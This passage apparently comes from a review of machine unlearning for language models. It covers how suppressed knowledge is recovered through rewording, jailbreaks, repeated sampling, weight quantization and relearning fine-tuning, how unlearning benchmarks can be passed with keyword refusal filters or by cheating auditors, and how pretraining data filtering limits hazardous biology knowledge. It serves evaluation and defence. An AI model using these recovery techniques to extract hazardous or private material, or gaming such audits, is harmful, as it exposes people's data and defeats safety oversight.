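COP helps, but each request leaves less room for later ones. In these experiments a request could use up to 256 directions per layer, so eight requests could fill a layer with 2,048 inputs. Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models of up to three billion weights, and did not try to recover the erased material. They warn against relying on COP alone for legal compliance.

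*FIT to Forget* covers a series of up to 300 unlearning requests, the longest for a language model in these studies. Its method skips text that largely repeats earlier requests, uses gentler unlearning for material the model depends on heavily, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for each request. After 300 requests, Llama 3 8B scored 65.6% on MMLU, against 66.0% for the reference model. With plain gradient ascent, it scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing, and could no longer solve any problems in a standard school mathematics test.

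The forgetting itself held up less well. Xu and colleagues measured how closely the model's behavior on the forget set matched that of a reference model that had never seen it, and the score fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. All the texts were short and synthetic, and the "harmful" ones were things like rumors, so the study is a poor guide to removing 300 novels or a body of hazardous knowledge. On the larger Qwen3 14B, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 74.3%, against 84.8% for the reference model.

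Results also vary widely between research groups. Belieni and colleagues found that ALKN, the method from the paper on cascading degradation, destroyed almost all of a model's usefulness within five requests. Xu and colleagues report that ALKN kept most of a larger model's general knowledge after 300 requests. The models, texts and settings differed, so a developer shouldn't rely on either figure without testing its own model.

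Models that process images have the same problem. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026), the best existing method left a model with 76.7% accuracy on questions about pictures after 20 unlearning requests and 48.0% after 100. The paper's method scored 28.8 points higher after 100. A developer could avoid some of this damage by collecting requests and processing them together, though the GDPR doesn't allow erasure requests to be delayed indefinitely.

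### Whether to call it unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a specified set of data. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, RMU as making the model unreliable on certain inputs, and the 2023 *Harry Potter* experiment as editing the model's knowledge. WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. They also criticize later studies that use TOFU but leave out its retrained reference model and count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting.

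In their best example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to make the model unlearn it. If the model refuses to answer the questions in that data, it would pass most tests of unlearning. But the model may have become better at mathematics in general, and it would keep that advantage, which a model retrained without the data would not have.

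The obvious reply, which Yoon and colleagues discuss, is that people encounter a model's behavior and never its weights, as with filters. Retraining a large model to check also often costs too much. Yoon and colleagues accept that controlling outputs is often enough. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if researchers tied each one to suitable evidence.

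The reply is convincing for claims about outputs but weaker in Munich and under the strict reading of the GDPR, where the weights matter too. Wording matters most in letters to regulators. A developer that writes "we have unlearned your data" after a few hours of NPO is making a claim about the weights that it probably can't support.

Even unlearning that meets the strict definition may disappoint the person who asked for the deletion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, found that when training data contained paraphrases or close variants of the target, most methods failed to remove its influence, and even retraining without the target fell short. They conclude that these methods do not satisfy the definition of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would disagree about retraining, because in their view a model may legitimately learn the same fact from data that nobody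 asked to delete. Their position is more consistent, but it leaves the engineer to find every paraphrase of the patient's record.

Changing a model's weights does not remove information from the rest of the product. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that the information can survive in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of AI agents.

### Style, characters and fan fiction

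Copyright can also cover characters, plots and invented worlds if an author has developed them in enough detail, and an unlearning method aimed at wording may leave these in place. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch and English translations, and then used NPO to make it forget roughly a quarter of the passages. A second AI model compared the outputs with the originals and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

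Before unlearning, the model reproduced the passages almost perfectly. Afterwards it produced no exact matches, and the scores for writing style and narrative voice fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35. The original model, before training on any of the passages, averaged 0.18 for style in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Some outputs after unlearning still counted as very similar or nearly identical to the source in their characters or invented world. Style scores stayed above 0.8 for works the model was supposed to keep, whether by the same authors or by others.

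Some of the remaining similarity may come from the prompts rather than the weights. The unlearned model's prompts named characters, settings or events from the passage and asked for a scene in the author's style, while the original model's prompts were more abstract. Some overlap would be natural even if the unlearned model had forgotten everything. The scores also come from an AI judge, which the researchers checked against 50 text pairs of their own, and the researchers don't present the scores as findings of infringement.

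Scharrenberg and Sun also cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues, which found that models can pass tests on the forget set and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction. This is unsurprising, because fan fiction about a novel doesn't have to share any sentences with it. The developer could add fan fiction, reviews and summaries to the forget set, but that would also erase texts whose authors never complained and much of what the model may lawfully say about the book.

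## Testing whether unlearned material is gone or hidden

Suppose an engineer has run one of these methods on the developer's model and reports that it has unlearned the publisher's novel, and someone now has to sign a letter saying so. The engineer's score shows that the model did badly on some questions about the novel, but not whether the text is gone from the weights or the model has only stopped producing it. It makes sense to start with the least demanding tests, because one clear failure is enough to rule out signing the letter, and to run more demanding ones only if the model keeps passing.

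The signer should set the pass mark for each test before seeing any results. The survey by Xu and colleagues proposes that a claim should pass only if the leftover influence stays under its limit for every route and every kind of attack on the list, the model remains useful enough, and unrelated material has changed little. If the tester skips anything on the list, the claim is unsupported, regardless of the other results. The survey also recommends later checks, since an update to the model can bring the material back.

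### Direct questions

The tester asks the model for the opening of the novel, the patient's diagnosis or the answer to a multiple-choice question on virology. This detects material that an ordinary user could still get by asking directly. A pass proves that these questions no longer retrieve the material when worded this way, and many published claims of unlearning have little other evidence.

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used one set of questions about the material to forget and a separate set about the material to keep. They then showed how easily a developer could pass such a test. In TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, every question-and-answer pair contains the author's full name. Without changing the model's weights, they added a filter that searched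 for the names in the forget set and replaced any matching response with a refusal. It scored at least 99.7% on forgetting and 100% on keeping.

Thaker and colleagues also asked about two authors at once, one the model was supposed to forget and one it was supposed to remember. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right, as it should. A model trained to refuse declined both questions. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot questions about forgotten material, let the model answer both correctly. Thaker and colleagues also took multiple-choice questions that an unlearned model should still be able to answer and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in WMDP's forget data. The original model generally did slightly better, since the new option was easy to rule out. The model unlearned with RMU dropped almost to the level of guessing, apparently because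 it was reacting to the word.

A model can also pass because it is broken. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *Leak@k* that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. Testers should therefore read some of the answers as well as count the wrong ones.

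Scores on direct questions have improved a lot since 2024. In *BLADE* (2026), an AI judge gave answers about forgotten TOFU authors an average leakage score of 0.01 with the new method, compared with 1.23 with NPO. But the method still did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set afterwards.

### Reworded questions, other languages and derived material

Unlearning can depend on the wording of the forget set, so the tester should ask for the same material in other words, over several turns, in other languages and through facts that imply it. For example, an unlearned model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on.

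*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six kinds of indirect question to test how much of a model's original accuracy each unlearning method removed, across three models of up to 32 billion weights. One method removed 63.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions that chain two facts together, the usual kind of indirect question, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backward from a false consequence. Another method increased the same model's accuracy on some kinds of question.

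Small changes to a prompt can recover knowledge that a model seemed to have forgotten. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing a question's key words recovered about twice as much forgotten knowledge as sampling random answers did. Qian and colleagues did not always find this advantage. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, sampling recovered 49% of the forgotten answers to simple questions, while repeating the key words recovered 31%. Since either method can recover more than the other, a tester should use both.

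Newer unlearning methods leave less material recoverable. The method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) cut recovery through paraphrased questions from about 40% with a version of NPO to 28%, and recovery through jailbreaks from 54% to 38%. But few regulators would accept that a patient's record was gone if jailbreaks still recovered 38% of it.

The evidence is incomplete for languages other than English. Qian and colleagues tested only in English and say forgotten facts might still leak in other languages. Yoon and colleagues list multilingual questions among the simple changes that often bring back supposedly forgotten content. A developer with customers in Germany and Hungary should at least test in German and Hungarian.

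Material derived from a novel includes retellings, characters and fan fiction. Scharrenberg and Sun built an AI judge that can compare these with the original and check whether an exception such as parody or quotation might apply, though a lawyer would have to confirm its verdicts. For facts, Xu and colleagues found in *Forgetting Similar Samples* that unlearned models could still answer new questions similar to the ones they had supposedly forgotten.

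Passing these tests shows that the forgetting holds for every wording the tester tried. No tester can try every possible wording, and someone may find a new jailbreak soon after the letter goes out.

### Repeated sampling

Repeated tries can bring out a forgotten answer just as they can extract a memorized passage. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this with a score they call leak@k. They generated 200 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would reveal the truth. Suppose two of the 200 do. The chance that a random 128 of them include at least one of the two is

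1 − (72 × 71)/(200 × 199) ≈ 0.87

so a leak that shows up in 1% of answers is close to certain for a persistent user. The table gives their results for TOFU on a small Llama model.

| Model | Leakage with 1 answer | Leakage with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the paper's own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

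The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 answers because, with that many guesses, it was often right. In a test on news articles, the researchers asked which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. The model unlearned with NPO gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries, but so did the retrained model.

A pass mark of zero would therefore fail a model that had never seen the data. NPO's 0.745 looks bad because it is well above 0.622. RULE's near-zero score is excellent if the aim is to stop disclosure, but a model that is right far less often than one without the data has probably learned to avoid the right answers. This test also suits RULE unusually well, because RULE finds leaked answers through sampling and trains against them.

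Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Chatbots often sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability called top-p. On TOFU, sampling more answers barely increased leakage with top-p at 0.2 but increased it steeply with top-p at 1. The tester should use the most permissive settings that users can choose. A pass then means that, within that number of tries, the answer appears no more often than chance would explain. The test doesn't cover what happens if someone changes the weights.

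### Reading the model's activations

A model may compute an answer internally and then not give it. To detect this, a tester trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on questions it wasn't trained on, the knowledge is still in the model.

A tester learns much less from a probe that fails to find the knowledge than from one that finds it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although people can still jailbreak those models. RMU scrambles the activations that the probe reads, but the weights may still hold the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found the same weakness in the logit lens, a technique that translates each layer's activations into likely next words. The logit lens can miss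 knowledge in models with altered activations, and fine-tuning such models often restored their accuracy to near the original level.

Other internal tests measure how much unlearning changed the model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that small changes near the output layer can ruin a model's test scores while the underlying features stay intact. It recommends comparing the model's internal representations before and after unlearning to help distinguish reversible from lasting forgetting.

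Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how sensitive a model's predictions on a text are to each weight, and how much unlearning changed that pattern of sensitivity. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the twelve unlearning methods shifted the pattern by less than 0.1% for WMDP's hazardous texts. The RMU method shifted it by 7% for those texts and by 6% for related texts the model was supposed to keep. They warn that a large shift proves only that something changed. A tiny shift is reason to doubt that the material was removed, although a small forget set may need only a small change.

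### Compressing the weights

Companies often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization can accidentally undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve usefulness kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

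Rounding explains the result. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the permitted values are 25 apart, and with 8 bits they are about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, 4-bit compression rounds both numbers to 0 and erases the change, while 8-bit compression rounds them to about 3.1 and 9.4 and preserves it. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so coarse rounding gives many weights the same values they would have had without unlearning. 8-bit compression revealed very little of the unlearned material, which fits this explanation.

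On the *Harry Potter* books, compression raised the copying score of a model unlearned with one version of NPO from 0.4 to 66 out of 100. The retrained model's score went from 14.3 to 13.6, which rules out the idea that compression simply makes models copy more.

Zhang and colleagues proposed making larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With this fix, the same version of NPO stayed at 0 after compression. But when they combined the fix with a form of gradient ascent, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

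Two years later, Qian and colleagues found that compression still brought back more than 80% of the simple answers that NPO had suppressed, on all three of their models. Some newer methods did better, but unevenly. With one called PALU, compression recovered nothing from the 32-billion-weight model but 51% from the 14-billion-weight one. Random sampling still recovered 30% from the larger model.

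This test takes little compute and no further training, so there is little excuse for skipping it, especially if customers will use a compressed version. A pass proves only that unlearning changed the weights enough for the change to survive rounding. That change may have hidden the material more firmly instead of removing it.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger set the standard for this test with an exact definition of removal. Take a question nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The information is gone if

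I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from random variation, if the true answer had been 1949.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they approximated it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of different historical events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Correct answers about the rest could hardly have come from the fine-tuning, so the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

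The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. Even much stronger unlearning, which badly damaged the model's other knowledge, often failed to prevent fine-tuning from restoring that accuracy.

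Facts added by fine-tuning were generally harder to recover. The researchers taught a model the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, they recovered less than 35%. This is a reason to distrust results on TOFU, where the facts to forget also come from fine-tuning, because a patient's record or a virology paper in a real model usually comes from pretraining.

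In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 65% of a set of four-option virology questions correctly. After unlearning, it scores 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A tester then briefly fine-tunes it on facts unrelated to those in the questions, and its score rises to 60%. Fine-tuning has restored 33 of the 38 points that unlearning removed, or 87%.

The fine-tuning might have taught the model something useful for the test, such as how to handle multiple-choice questions. To check, the tester gives the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the virology data, and it scores 30%. The unlearned model scored 60%, so the fine-tuning cannot account for the other 30 points, and the tester concludes that the material was hidden. With 157 questions, the number in each of Deeb and Roger's test sets, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 8 points either way, far too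 small to explain the gap. If the unlearned model had scored only 32%, it would have passed the test.

Recovery rates need careful interpretation because researchers calculate them differently. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original still scored 65%, the recovery rate in this example would be 92%. A model that guessed at random would get 38%, so the reference model's score matters more than the recovery rate.

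Whether fine-tuning restores unlearned material can depend on the data used. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) showed that a small amount of related public text could restore forgotten passages that the text did not contain. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones restored them after a few updates, while sentences on the same topic sometimes restored nothing. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that irrelevant data failed to restore hazardous knowledge, but that biology data could restore cybersecurity knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated examples could reverse an erasure in small networks, mostly by moving the weights in the direction opposite to the erasure. Because a model may pass a test on one dataset by luck, it is safer to try several, including one in the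 same format as the test questions, and report the worst result.

Several recent papers test unlearning by fine-tuning the model on the forget set itself. This teaches the material again, so only the speed of recovery is informative. A model treated with the method in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* took 820 training steps to return to 90% of the original level, compared with 290 for a version of NPO. The extra 530 steps would hardly deter an attacker who has downloaded the weights. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower recovery than with older methods, though its method does not match retraining.

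A method can also easily look robust by forgetting less. If a relearning attack raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and another's from 27% to 60%, the first regains fewer points, but both end up with the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Models unlearned with its method still recovered less accuracy than those unlearned with the method it builds on.

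Passing this test is the best evidence of removal that the developer can get from its own model, but Deeb and Roger say it is not a guarantee. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. The test also works poorly for skills, because fine-tuning a model on some programming problems helps it solve others whether or not it could program before.

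### Comparison with a retrained reference

Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed data can improve every test above. The tester samples, compresses and fine-tunes both models in the same way and looks for differences. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) scores relearning this way, though for systems that store facts as links between entities rather than for language models. It also cites work on image classifiers in which fine-tuning only on the data to be kept restored the removed knowledge in most of the unlearned models, but not in a retrained model.

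The comparison detects too much forgetting as well as too little. Zhang and colleagues' retrained model scored 14.3 for copying *Harry Potter*, so a score of 0 may satisfy the publisher but does not support a claim that the material was removed.

Passing the test proves that the two models behave alike under the conditions the tester tried. Xu and colleagues stress in their survey that agreement on a limited set of prompts is not exact unlearning.

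If retraining costs too much, a developer can use a cheaper control and run the relearning test on invented facts the model has never seen. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birth years, and the model scored at most 31.2%. This result measures what a model can score through fine-tuning and guessing alone, but not how a real model trained without the virology papers would behave. The developer can also train two small models, one with the novel and one without, and try its unlearning method on the first. Success there is encouraging but may not carry over to larger models, which memorize more.

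### Why outsiders find this hard

The publisher and the regulator usually have access only to the chatbot, so they cannot compress the model's weights, read its activations or, in most cases, fine-tune it themselves. Thaker and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot get the training data either, so they cannot retrain a model without the disputed material for comparison.

Membership inference tests are an unreliable way around this for large models. They estimate whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar new text. A large model may be trained on most documents only once, and a new news article resembles thousands of old ones. Deeb and Roger add that these tests check for a document, while a safety team cares about a fact that could have come from many documents. Unlearning can also distort the result by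 making the model assign the text a lower probability than text it was never trained on.

A developer can pass an unlearning test by luck. If it tries twenty unlearning settings, and each has a 5% chance of passing when it should fail, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer can then report that one. It can also cheat, for instance by training the model on the auditor's questions or by serving a different model from the one it submitted.

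An unlearning method can pass a test it should fail even when nobody intends to cheat. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier recognized WMDP questions by a phrase that the testing software put in front of them. Without the phrase, the classifier did worse than chance.

An auditor can prevent some of this by keeping the test questions secret, choosing the fine-tuning data, and checking that the deployed weights are the ones it tested. It is still hard to prove which data produced those weights, because different datasets can produce almost the same model. Deletion logs and stored copies of the training files may be better evidence of what a developer did than anything in the model, if the auditor trusts the logs.

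Unlearning can expose the people it was meant to protect. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with the retained data and ordinary access to a model could work out whose information it had unlearned.

### Legal questions and safety questions

Which tests matter depends on the claim in the letter. The first three claims in the table are legal, and the last two concern safety.

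| Claim | Tests that decide it | Result that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot no longer recites the novel | Direct requests, reworded requests and repeated sampling, on the version users get | A long, near-exact passage within a realistic number of tries |
| The weights no longer contain the novel | Repeated sampling, compression, and relearning with other books | Passages that a model without the novel would not produce |
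| The weights no longer contain the patient's record | Indirect questions, repeated sampling and relearning, compared with a reference | Better answers about the patient than the reference gives |
| The hosted model cannot help with a pathogen | Reworded questions, jailbreaks and practical tasks | Useful help, wherever the model learned it |
| The published model cannot help with a pathogen | The same tests after compression and serious attempts at fine-tuning | Useful help at a cost an attacker could afford |

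If a legal claim concerns a model's outputs, failing a relearning test hardly matters as long as users cannot fine-tune the model. It matters more if the claim concerns the weights. GEMA won in Munich using simple prompts, and it is unclear how those judges would treat lyrics that came back only after fine-tuning. The European Data Protection Board's standard covers any means someone is reasonably likely to use, and it would be hard to argue that this excludes a brief fine-tuning run on a model anyone can download.

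Legal and safety claims also need different thresholds. A model that guesses the patient's illness only as often as a reference model retrained without the record may satisfy a demand for deletion, because it gains nothing from the record. A safety team may need the model to know less than the reference does, or may accept knowledge remaining in the weights if it is hard enough to extract. Deeb and Roger accept the latter approach in principle, but note that researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

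Given the results in the illustrative example, the developer could truthfully say that its model no longer answers the virology questions when asked directly, but not that the knowledge has been removed. The developer should not publish the weights on the assumption that the knowledge is gone.

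## Leaving data out before training

If the developer is training a new model anyway, it can leave the novel and the virology papers out of the training data, so the model has nothing to unlearn. The lawyers and the safety team would each give the engineer a list of documents to delete. The lawyers would choose documents based on who owns them and what the owners have allowed, and the safety team would choose based on what someone could learn from them. The novel would be only on the lawyers' list, and a virology paper that anyone is free to use would be only on the safety team's list.

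### Training on openly licensed text

The most cautious legal policy is to train only on text that anyone may use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including government documents, patents, Wikipedia, research papers, program code and American books published before 1929. They accepted public domain works and works under licenses that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rules out the Creative Commons licenses that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

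People often repost other people's work online under an open license they had no right to grant, so the researchers left out several well-known collections. To find usable web pages, they searched for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice may cover only one photograph on a page. They still expect the data to include some protected text, such as passages from recent books quoted in government publications.

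They trained two models of seven billion weights, called Comma, on the collection, one for one trillion tokens and the other for two trillion. The one-trillion-token version beat models of similar size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on academic knowledge and programming but worse on everyday common sense. The Common Pile has few personal blogs or tutorials and little writing about hobbies and sports, all of which seem to help with common sense.

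These comparisons favor Comma slightly, because the other models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the tests. To reach even two trillion tokens for Comma, the researchers repeated some sources up to 16 times, and repetition increases memorization. Reciting a patent is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but many open licenses require credit to the author, which chatbots usually don't give when they recite a Wikipedia article.

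### Honoring opt-outs

A developer can instead use the open web but leave out sites whose owners object. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Swiss models trained this way on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Collections of web text go back years and at best respect the opt-outs in force on the day of each crawl. The Apertus team applied sites' January 2025 robots.txt files to everything collected since 2013. If a newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015.

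The team checked the robots.txt files of the million English sites and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text. If a site's file was unavailable, they treated its pages as usable. The filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

Some of the same researchers measured how this affects a model's ability. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion weights that differed only in whether the training data respected opt-outs. Over ten general tests, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the other averaged 42.5%. When they also removed 1,158 news sites, the average was 42.6%. Differences this small are probably noise.

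The compliant model did do worse on narrower tests, which measured how well it recalled facts from tables and lists and rejected false claims written to fool language models. Leaving out medical sites also hurt its performance on medicine. When the researchers put those sites back near the end of a longer training run, scores on two medical tests rose from 61.4% to 63.0% and from 44.5% to 46.9%. These are modest gaps in small models, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether larger models would show the same ones. The gaps may also grow as more sites opt out.

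### Keeping a text but memorizing less of it

Sometimes a developer wants to train on a text without having the model recite it. The simplest measure is to delete duplicates. Kandpal and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. This test catches a second copy of a novel but misses a thousand reviews that all quote its first page.

Apertus was also trained with a method called Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50. The model reads the skipped tokens but isn't trained to predict them. A fixed calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones to skip, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage appears. To recite the passage later, the model has to guess them. A 500-token passage contains about ten skipped tokens, and if the model guessed each one correctly 30% of the time, it would recite the whole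 passage exactly about six times in a million.

To test this, the researchers planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. When they gave the finished models the beginning of a passage, the continuation was hardly any closer to the original than it was for passages the models had never seen. The models reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages largely intact, all from works with many copies on the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These copies break lines in different places, which changes which tokens the method skips, so the model learns from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

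This exception is a concern for the publisher, because a best seller also circulates in many slightly different copies and excerpts. The planted passages were identical each time, which is the easiest case for the method. Because Goldfish loss still trains the model on about 98% of the tokens, it would do very little to keep a virology paper's findings out of the weights.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

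For the safety team, the most important study is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model trained without material on dangerous biology still lacks that knowledge after someone tries to add it.

The researchers began with a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. A program searched the training data for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of the total. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers left out the classifier and deleted every document the list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.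 This version could easily delete a news story about contaminated lettuce if it named a couple of pathogens.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them on the biology questions in WMDP. A model can do fairly well on those questions without knowing any virology, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge showed no clear loss.

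Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the biology documents over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. Deeb and Roger's relearning test works because training on unrelated facts can restore hidden knowledge. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

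This still only delays an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. I expect this to be true of unpublished laboratory know-how, but much less so of published papers, which anyone can download.

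The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. When given abstracts of biology papers, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well on 1,000 questions the researchers had prepared from them. This matters because many chatbots now search the web. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no defense worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers note that someone who can already find the right paper gains less from the model. The developer of a hosted service could even make use of this weakness by letting vetted scientists connect the model to a database of the papers left out of training, while refusing everyone else.

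Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behavior. Two other groups removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn toxicity from almost any text, whereas the details of a virus appear in only a small set of documents. Their models were fairly weak and not chatbots, and all the tests were multiple choice, so the study doesn't show how well filtering would prevent someone from getting practical laboratory help from a chatbot.

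### Finer filters and stronger resistance

Deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An article about growing vegetables indoors could stay in the training data and lose only its remarks about E. coli. In one version, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

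The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing power to a 30th. Both effects grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their knowledge of biology also fell slightly. The researchers could still train the models to refuse medical questions, which matters if the developer wants a refusal instead of a wrong answer.

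Every filter makes mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from the few hazardous documents that get through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the effect of such mistakes by reserving some of the model's weights for the unwanted knowledge before training. Documents labeled as hazardous could change only the reserved weights, while the model trained on clearly harmless documents with those weights switched off. Uncertain documents could change any of the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

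The method can tolerate some missed labels because unlabeled hazardous documents also mostly changed the reserved weights. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, ordinary filtering became much less effective when it missed even a little Spanish, while the new method declined more slowly. The researchers then used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology, it kept more general knowledge than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The models had at most 254 million weights, so these results don't establish that the method works at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

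Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents their filter had removed. Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training resumed after each step and presumably repaired most of the damage.

They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with suppression needed more than those trained with filtering alone, and the gap grew with model size, from about 3 times as much for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest, which had about a billion weights. Suppression hardly changed how well the largest model predicted general text, though it harmed prediction of biology text a little more than filtering alone did.

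These three studies all used RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, as a comparison. The table shows how much fine-tuning each approach withstood in the largest model tested, as a multiple of what RMU withstood.

| Study | Model size and subject removed | Filtering whole documents | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights, medicine | 1.5 times | 13 times |
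| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights, biology | 6.5 to 7 times | 7 times |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights, medicine | 0.7 times | 14 times |

Filtering whole documents looks weakest in Glarou and Jaggi's study because they applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, so RMU benefited from the filtering too. Even allowing for that, the results vary too much for me to promise a regulator any particular multiple. Shilov and colleagues' method hardly beat a strict filter on this measure, but it tolerates mislabeled data better and preserves more related knowledge.

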